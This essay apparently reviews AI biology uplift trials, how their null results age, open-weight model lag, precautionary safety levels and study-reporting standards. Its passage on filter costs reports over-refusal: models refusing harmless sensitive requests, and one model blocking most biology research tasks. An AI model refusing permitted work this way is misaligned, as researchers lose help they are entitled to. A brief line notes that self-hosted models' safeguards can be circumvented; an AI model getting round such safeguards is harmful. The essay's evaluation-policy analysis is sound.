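So far the comparison has been with the newest and strongest models, which are closed. Their developers keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and let people use the model only through a service the developer controls. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. These open-weight models may matter more than closed ones for judging misuse, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that users who host such a model themselves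 can circumvent its safeguards.

Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. The results of an old trial can therefore be out of date for the best closed models but still roughly apply to the models anyone can download.

By general capability, the models in the Active Site trial had open-weight equivalents around the time its results appeared. In Epoch AI's data, o3 scores 147.3 on the index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 148.2 and came out on 27 January 2026, three weeks before Hong and colleagues published. In April, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial by this measure. The uncertainty intervals overlap a great deal, so none of these differences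 is firm. The participants also used their models without safety classifiers, which is closer to using a downloaded model than a commercial chatbot.

For a few months, then, the trial may have been better evidence about open-weight models than about the closed models its readers were using. That period has probably ended, because open-weight models have kept improving. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both appeared after Epoch AI made its estimate.

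The same reasoning applies to other studies. If the tested model is older than the open-weight lag when a study comes out, somebody has probably published the weights of a comparable model. The median model age in Iacono's sample of papers was 281 days, or about nine months. A positive result on a closed model of that age suggests that no developer can still control access to that help.

### How good is the four-month estimate?

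For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the closed frontier was not significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch AI averages these daily lags. The test for catching up is lenient. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

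The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Closed models gain 14 to 16 points a year, so they take six to seven months to gain 8 points. The 90% interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and 11 points would take eight or nine months. Six months seems a better summary than four of when an open-weight model will match a closed one, as opposed to when it might plausibly have done so.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Leading companies don't always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 fit the second reason. On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5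 scored 78.0%. Developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen, although the second test may also simply be harder.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public with private benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate the lag if the people running them use outside hosting companies that serve a degraded version of an open-weight model.

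Several estimates cover only cyber attacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer tests of that kind.

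| Estimate | Capability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

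The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The cyber gap had been shrinking from the six to ten months that AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that its newer figure doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 together. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

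Whether one model appears to lag behind others can depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known security flaws, ahead of both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It showed no lag by that measure. But Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and it came behind both rivals on a test that also requires building working attacks.

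None of these figures is about biology, and AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them than American models did, but CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether its answers were correct. A model with the same general score as o3 could be better or worse than o3 at helping a novice in a laboratory. The most direct check would be to replay the Active Site transcripts to open-weight models.

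### Decisions made without a result

Developers have to choose safeguards for a new model before a human trial of it can give conclusive results. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

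The decision depended on where Anthropic's policy placed the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that stricter protections applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic had determined that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sufficiently far below. Opus 4 did clearly better on several proxy tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved unlike any model they had tried. The report concludes that the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It also observes that a model's status takes longer to determine as models get closer to a threshold.

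A quick benchmark can show that a model is far below a threshold, but if the model is close, only a large and careful uplift trial could determine whether it has crossed. By the time that trial is finished, the company will have released a newer model. A rule that required proof of danger would therefore take longest to apply in the cases where danger was most plausible.

OpenAI made a similar choice two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the new agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though OpenAI admits it had no definitive evidence of this. OpenAI considers its tests a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more. One sign of danger was the agent's score on ten hard biology questions. It got four right, compared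 with an average of 1.5 for o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A difference of two or three questions is thin evidence of uplift, but OpenAI only had to decide whether it could rule uplift out. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card treats the model released in August the same way, in nearly the same words.

Neither company relied on a null result from an older model, and under the assumption above neither could have. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found no significant uplift in January 2024, but that result didn't establish an upper limit on what an agent released in July 2025 could do.

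Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But its 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5*, a later model, treats that model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level the company now calls CB-1. Anthropic judged that its models had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models.

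### Do new models get new human trials?

Anthropic's 2026 system cards suggest that some models are evaluated with people. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each had trials involving people, and MCNAIR describes several human-run evaluations of Mythos 5.1 alongside the automated ones. All three were major releases, and two were from the company's most capable line.

Other releases relied more on comparison with other models. The contents of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, a 2025 addendum to the Opus 4 card, list automated evaluations and tests to rule out the next safety level, but do not name an uplift trial. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. The Sonnet 5 card makes a similar argument.

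If Mythos 5 falls short of a threshold and a weaker model scores below it on every relevant test, the weaker model presumably falls short too. Within the limits of those tests, the argument is sound, and it reserves scarce human trials for the models that need them. But the weaker model's rating can't be more certain than the rating of the model it is compared with. If the judgment about Mythos 5 was close, the same doubt applies to every later model that Anthropic clears by comparison with it.

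Small steps can also add up. A company could run a human trial on one model, then release five updates, each 2 ECI points above the last, and find no material change each time because it compares each update only with its predecessor. The fifth update would be 10 points above the model tested in the trial, a larger gap than the one between o1 and GPT-5. The company could prevent this by comparing every update with the last model that had a human trial.

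Evaluators rely on automated tests partly because they have little time. SecureBio had access to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 for its assessment, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. Eight days is long enough to run question sets and computer-based tasks, but not a laboratory trial.

Automated tests could support results from human trials better than they do now. Before applying a null result to its next model, a company could replay the trial's transcripts to the old and new models. If the new model gave better answers at the points where participants had gone wrong, the company could no longer rely on the old result.

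### Rules on testing again

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers both re-evaluation and carry-over. Under the July 2025 version of its safety and security chapter, signatories should update their risk report on a model if developments materially undermine the external validity of its evaluations. They must also send updates on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

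The code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk. A developer can therefore use results from a stronger model to clear a weaker one, but can't use an old null result to clear a more capable successor. That restriction is right if the assumption about newer models holds. The rule is weakest in its reliance on benchmarks, because two models with equal scores near the top of a saturated test may differ a great deal in how much they help people.

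Company thresholds can also change between evaluations. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety levels, redefined the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change, but the new wording seems harder to meet. A finding that one model fell short under version 3.3 isn't directly comparable with a finding about its predecessor under the old wording.

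These arrangements mostly don't cover open-weight models, at least in the United States. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones. Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Two weeks is enough time for more automated testing, but not for a human trial.

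### Acting early, and what it costs

*Risky Business*, an assessment by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. It regards this as the kind of precaution that new technologies require. Anthropic adds a practical reason for such precaution. Safeguards take time to get right, so it wanted to practise before it needed them.

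The open-weight lag strengthens the case for acting early. The Active Site trial took more than a year from planning to publication. If a company had waited for a study like that before protecting a new model, a comparable open-weight model would probably have appeared first. The company would then have left its model unprotected throughout the period when safeguards could make the most difference. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because a developer can relax a filter in an afternoon, but nobody can recall published weights, as AISI points out.

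The lag also limits what the safeguards achieve. Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. On 25 July, 64 days later, the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of a version of Qwen3 that scores 145.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4. General scores are weak evidence of ability in biology, and Opus 4 may well have stayed ahead there for much longer. But if open-weight models follow within months, restrictions on a closed model delay misuse rather than prevent it. The value of the delay depends on how others use it. AISI describes the gap in cyber capability as preparation time for defenders, who can fix weaknesses while the most capable systems are still under control. Defences are slower in biology, so a few months would help less there.

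Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 filters would sometimes block harmless requests, though it expected this to affect only a narrow range of traffic. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that, on a test of harmless requests in sensitive areas, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Its refusals were mostly on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The 0.23% figure covers refusals in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ASL-3 filters. Refusals also affect users unevenly. Somebody who plans holidays with Claude will never notice them, whereas a virologist might lose much of the model's value, particularly with Fable 5.2, which blocks most biology research tasks.

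Exemptions can reduce this burden. Anthropic lets organisations it has vetted bypass certain filters while it monitors their use. The scheme favours institutions that already have a relationship with the company, so small laboratories and independent researchers may find it harder to get access. Some will presumably turn to open-weight models, which answer more freely and which nobody monitors. People defending against cyberattacks can also need unrestricted models. The Next Web reports that the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt within a week, faster than a hospital can.

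A more basic objection to precaution is that it may never end. If a company applies safeguards because it can't exclude a danger, it needs strong evidence that the danger is absent before removing them. A null result on last year's model isn't strong enough, and neither is a small trial of this year's. Only a large trial of a current, unrestricted model could justify relaxing the safeguards, and the company has little reason to pay for one if its safeguards already satisfy regulators and customers. Academic biologists and others who would benefit most from the evidence usually can't get the unrestricted model to run the trial themselves.

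That objection seems stronger against open-ended precaution than against acting early. When a model clearly outperforms its predecessors on relevant tasks, waiting would mean relying on the old null result where it is least informative. But a developer that acts on suspicion could commit in advance to what would change its mind, for instance by naming the task, the population and the largest risk ratio it would accept as safe. Without such a commitment, users who lose access cannot tell whether the restriction still rests on unresolved uncertainty or has become the default.

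## How can a study be designed and reported so that its result stays usable?

A developer can keep such a commitment only if people can still work out a year later what the original study tested, and often they can't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a table of uplift studies with a column for the models. One entry reads "Anonymized LLMs", and another, apparently for the Active Site trial, reads only "Mid-2025". Hong and colleagues named their models and gave the dates, so in that case the table omitted details that the study had reported.

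Better reporting would prevent much of this with little effort. Changing a study's design takes more work, but it can produce results that researchers can link to newer models.

### What the checklists cover

McCaslin and colleagues developed the STREAM reporting standard in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers who follow it report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, and the prompts, settings and tools they used to elicit the model's abilities. They also state which results would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. They report what would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they registered this before testing, and they predict how models will perform in the near future.

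A prediction of how scores will change is especially useful to somebody who reads the report late. Suppose a company finds no dangerous capability and predicts that scores will rise by five points over the next year. If they rise by 20, readers have a reason to doubt the old conclusion before anyone repeats the test.

STREAM's summary checklist doesn't include the dates of testing. Its criteria apply to benchmarks, and for uplift studies STREAM offers only preliminary guidance in an appendix, on topics such as statistical power, AI built into search engines, and cheating in the control arm. A company could meet every criterion and still describe a human trial poorly. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

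Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI (currently version 1.2), a 13-item checklist for papers that test a named model on an applied task. Iacono proposes Model Facts, a shorter record that also covers the access route, the region and, where relevant, the cost. The table shows how the three proposals treat dates and settings.

| What the researchers report | VERSIO-AI 1.2 | STREAM | Model Facts |
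|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Item 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Dates of testing | Item 3 | Not listed | Yes |
| Whether the model reasoned before answering, and how much | Items 7 and 8 | Under elicitation | Reasoning effort |
| Web search and other tools | Item 9 | Under elicitation | Yes |
| Scaffolding (software that lets a model work in several steps) | Item 10 | Under elicitation | Not listed |
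| Prompts | Item 11 | Under elicitation | System prompt |
| Randomness settings and number of runs | Item 12 | Number of runs | Yes |
| Active safeguards | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

An uplift study needs to report which safeguards were active, because a null result could come from the model's refusals rather than a lack of capability. It also needs to report when the model was tested, because a company can change a product without renaming it.

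Gringras and Salahshoor haven't settled which items should be compulsory. They propose in their paper that editors reject a submission without review if it omits the model version (item 1), a claim that matches the kind of model tested (item 5) or, where relevant, the reasoning mode (item 7). They estimate that this would add about two sentences to most papers. The separate specification for the checklist instead makes the model version and the test dates compulsory, and they acknowledge the conflict. The test dates should be compulsory for uplift studies, because without them a reader can't tell which version of the internet the control arm used, even if the model's identifier is exact.

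Secrecy is a weak reason to leave out a model's name or the dates of an experiment, since these details would rarely help anybody build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold sensitive material from the public report, show it to an independent body, and publish a statement from that body. This makes sense for the details of a biological task.

### Which conclusions need updating

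Iacono uses the term "claim currency" for the extent to which a conclusion is still supported after models and tools have changed. The term applies to individual claims because claims in the same paper can become outdated at different rates. Iacono distinguishes four types, shown here with examples from uplift studies.

| Type of claim | Example | How fast it is likely to age |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability | Novices with these models finished no more often than the control arm | Fast, after a major new model |
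| Behaviour of a product | Refusals hindered the teams that used the model | Fast, when the product or its rules change |
| Error patterns | The models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA | Varies |
| People and institutions | Programmers overestimated how much time AI saved them | Often slowly |

METR's early-2025 trial of programmers found a 19% slowdown, a result that ages quickly because it depended heavily on the tools of the time. The trial also found that developers misjudged their own speed. That finding may last longer because it is partly about people, but it also depends on the tools, since judging time may become harder when several agents work in the background.

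The third row shows why Iacono doesn't give error patterns a fixed lifetime. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that earlier models made in the Active Site trial, so an explanation of why a model failed to help can become outdated as quickly as the result itself.

### Rewriting an overbroad conclusion

Somebody might summarise the Active Site trial as "AI does not help novices with laboratory biology." A properly dated version would be:

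Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted three core tasks modelled on making a virus. One group had the internet alone, and the other had access to Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models, without safety classifiers. The second group could also use GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August. In the group with models, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group (risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate, and it did not test any later model.

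Iacono's template for a currency statement adds the type of claim, what has changed since the experiments, whether anyone has rerun part of the study, and when the next review is due. Here the claim is a point-in-time observation. More capable models have appeared since the experiments, and researchers have replayed some of the participants' questions to these newer models. Active Site expects data from a new study.

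Few journalists will copy a paragraph of this length, so the authors also need a short version that makes sense on its own: "A 2025 trial found no clear benefit from that year's models for laboratory novices, but could have missed a doubling." It includes the year, the population and the uncertainty, which summaries tend to omit.

### What practitioners say about changing models

Paskov and colleagues identify nine methodological challenges in uplift studies and rate only one as specific to language models: the model can change during the experiment, without notice and for some participants but not others. The practitioners they interviewed often couldn't see which version they were using. The risk grows with the length of the study, so it is far greater in a laboratory trial lasting weeks than in a question-and-answer test lasting an afternoon.

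Practitioners also described pressure to keep up with new models after a study ends. One imagined reviewers asking why the team hadn't tried another model, as if a human trial could be rerun as easily as a benchmark.

Another practitioner said that people confuse two questions: how well people can use AI for a task now and, often more important for safety, how well they would do with the same model a few years after its release, once they had become better at using it. To study the second question, a team might recruit practised users, give participants more training or provide better software. A study with untrained beginners mostly answers the first, even if it is meant to inform a decision about the second.

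A third worry is that modest increases in risk can add up unnoticed across trials, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's trial compares the newest model with whatever people already use, and each finds a modest risk ratio of 1.2. If 10% of people succeeded at the start, 12% succeed after the first year, 14.4% after the second and 17.3% after the third, a total rise of nearly three-quarters. Reporting success rates as well as ratios, and keeping one control arm without AI, would reveal the rise.

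These interviews took place in July and August 2025, so their findings may also be out of date. Developers may now give researchers better or worse information about model versions.

### Choosing models by a rule

In its plan, a team can give a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. The rule might be to use the public model from each of three companies that scores highest on a stated biology benchmark on the day the experiments begin. Active Site chose its models similarly.

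Choosing the model when the experiments begin keeps preparation time from adding to the model's age at publication. Suppose a team spends ten months preparing and two months running the experiments, then publishes six months later. A model chosen at the start of preparation would be at least 18 months old at publication, while one chosen when the experiments begin could be as little as eight months old.

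The drawback is that the team prepares for a model it hasn't seen. It has to guess the likely effect when deciding how many people to recruit, and it may have to renegotiate access with the developer or rewrite the training for participants. The interface can also cause problems, as the video and voice features did in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. A short pilot just before the start would catch such problems, but it would take some of the time the rule saves.

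The rule needs to be precise and fixed in advance, or a team could pick whichever model suits the answer it wants. SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning trials of medical AI, is a precedent. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, it requires researchers to plan how they will handle model updates.

The same guidelines recommend pinning the model once the experiments begin, which means using one version throughout. A model chosen by a rule can still be pinned, but pinning often requires the developer's help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) include versioned systems among the emerging solutions in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, the version of the interview study that RAND published in March. In the later version, they propose that developers guarantee a fixed model for the length of a study, through a secure research environment if necessary.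 Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but the model still becomes more dated from the first day of the study.

### Adding models during a trial

Active Site also added models while its trial was running. This kept the treatment close to what the public could use, but it made the result harder to attribute to any one model. GPT-5 was available for less than a third of the sessions, and by then participants had weeks of practice. If they had suddenly improved, nobody could have said how much was due to GPT-5 and how much to practice.

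The control arm solves only part of this problem. It shows how much people improve through practice without AI, but not how much they would have improved with more practice on the older models. Participants who have already finished a task also can't show any benefit from the new model on that task.

Giving participants the new model at different times would help. On release day, researchers could randomly assign half of the model arm to get it immediately and the other half to wait two weeks. During those two weeks, they could fairly compare the old and new models. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues similarly suggested studying staggered product launches, where some users get a new system before others for reasons unrelated to their skill.

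The comparison would have low statistical power in a trial of Active Site's size. With 38 people in each half, a rise in success from 20% to 40% would reach significance only about half the time. Staggering access also requires participants not to share accounts or advice. None of the biology trials covered so far staggered access in this way.

### Keeping an older model as a reference

A third arm that uses an older model can link a new trial to a previous one. Suppose two trials, a year apart, use the same task and produce these success rates:

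| | Internet only | 2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 10% | 20% | not available |
| 2026 trial | 15% | 30% | 40% |

In the 2026 trial, success was 30% with the 2025 model and 40% with the newer one, so the newer model improved success by a ratio of 1.33. Success with the 2025 model had been only 20% in the first trial, so something other than the model had also changed, perhaps the participants' skill or the internet. Without the middle column, success with the newest model would appear to have doubled, from 20% to 40%.

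Comparing two chatbots should also reduce the effect of participants' expectations on the result. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, but the team could put two chatbots behind the same plain interface and not reveal which is which. Some people would still guess from the style or speed of the answers. People may also object less to using last year's model than to using none, an objection that was the main obstacle in METR's follow-up.

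Comparing two working models takes many participants because the difference between them is usually smaller than the difference between a model and no model. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% with 80% power would take about 360 people per arm, or 1,080 across three arms. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, about $12,400 each. At that rate, another arm of 77 people would add nearly $1 million, although some costs, such as designing the tasks, wouldn't rise.

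The reference model also has to remain available. Developers retire old models and can alter the safeguards around those they keep. An open-weight model would be a safer reference, since researchers can store the weights and run the same version years later. It wouldn't be as strong as the best closed model, but it doesn't need to be, since a reference only has to stay the same.

Paskov and colleagues don't include an older-model arm among their nine proposed solutions, and none of the biology studies discussed here used one to link two trials. Linking trials this way is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that the extra arm is affordable across a series of uplift trials.

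### Rerunning a small part

Iacono's cheaper alternative is a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases that researchers choose in advance and rerun on a later model. They pick the cases most likely to change the conclusion, such as those near a pass mark or those that exposed an important failure. They publish the new results as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged.

This is easy when the model works by itself. In a human trial, the equivalent is to repeat one informative step with new participants. For the Active Site trial, that step could be planning the DNA assembly, which takes no laboratory work and accounted for many of the failures. The rerun could cast doubt on the old conclusion, but it couldn't replace the old estimate of how many people finish the whole sequence.

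A very small rerun may not even show whether the new model helps people more than the old one. If 10 of 20 people make a workable plan with the old model and 14 of 20 with the new one, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +50 percentage points. Iacono acknowledges that researchers still need to find out whether small reruns predict the results of full ones.

Iacono thinks rerunning a study after every release would be costly, disruptive and often unnecessary. A sensible trigger might be a major new model in the same family, a large change in tools, or a date set in advance. A team could also rerun the key step whenever the best model's capability score is 10 ECI points above that of the last model tested. At 14 to 16 points a year, that would mean a rerun every seven to nine months. For a biology study, a biology benchmark would be a better trigger, as long as models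 haven't already saturated it.

Researchers should repeat studies with null results first, because a better model is more likely to overturn a null result than a clear finding of uplift.

### Saving transcripts and other records

Rodriguez and colleagues could replay questions from the Active Site trial only because the trial team had kept the conversations. To allow such replays, a team needs to save every message and image, along with the time, the exact model, its settings and any refusals. It also needs records of what participants did next, such as their laboratory notebooks.

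Transcripts cost little to store, but permission to reuse them may be harder to get. Participants have to agree to later reuse before the study begins, and transcripts can contain personal details or, in biology studies, dangerous information. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which vetted researchers see more than the public does. This protects the material but limits who can check the analysis.

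A study can collect both detailed descriptions and an estimate of the effect. The Los Alamos researchers prefer close description to hypothesis testing and argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed records would give later researchers more to reuse, but the claim about what regulators and designers need is doubtful. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide whether to apply stricter safeguards to a new model, and a description without an estimate of the effect would have given them little basis for that decision.

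### Publishing sooner

A team can shorten the publication lag by releasing its main result soon after the experiments end and the full analysis later. Hong and colleagues published 180 days after their trial ended, when GPT-5 was 195 days old. A short report 30 days after the trial would have appeared when GPT-5 was 45 days old. Iacono similarly recommends a dated preprint for current evidence and a journal article for claims that authors expect to last.

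Working quickly leaves less time to find mistakes. Rushed figures can also mislead people long after the authors have added caveats. METR attached clear warnings to the results of its follow-up trial, but a later review apparently still described a speed-up as a slowdown.

Releasing results during a trial is riskier. Participants who learn that the model arm is ahead may change their behaviour, and control participants may start to cheat. Repeated checks also make a false positive more likely. If there is no real effect and a team tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive is about 8% after two evenly spaced looks and 14% after five. Statisticians can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, but the trial then needs more participants. A committee outside the team could see the interim data and warn a developer or government privately. This would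 avoid influencing participants, but the public would still have to wait for the results.

### Who would enforce any of this?

Checklists are easy to ignore. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting trials of medical AI, has covered algorithm versions since 2020. Yet in the audit by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, only half of the randomised trials that named a model gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract. Some of the rest may have given it later in the paper, but people who read only the abstract would miss it. Voluntary disclosure by AI companies seems to be getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 to 40.

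One proposal is for journals to build the compulsory reporting items into their submission forms, reviewers to check them, and funders to require disclosure and pay for access to expensive models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that journals which require authors to share data publish more reproducible results, which gives some reason to think compulsion works. But neither journals nor research funders control what an AI company puts in a system card, where much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities appears.

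Small teams may not manage all 33 guidelines for randomised trials, and the guidelines' authors warn that partial adoption doesn't work well because the parts depend on each other. For example, announcing the main outcome in advance is of little use if the team then doesn't report it. A team with limited time should probably record the model version, settings, safeguards and dates first, since nobody can reconstruct these later.

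There is no evidence that any of these frameworks improves decisions. According to the guidelines, they still need expert review and pilot testing, and the difficulty of evaluating fast-changing systems remains. Iacono couldn't fully complete his own statement for his paper because ChatGPT didn't show him which underlying model version had answered. Gringras and Salahshoor list six papers that meet their checklist within a limited scope, so compliance is at least possible. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, which could show whether reporting has improved, but they note that attributing any improvement to the checklist would require a separate study.
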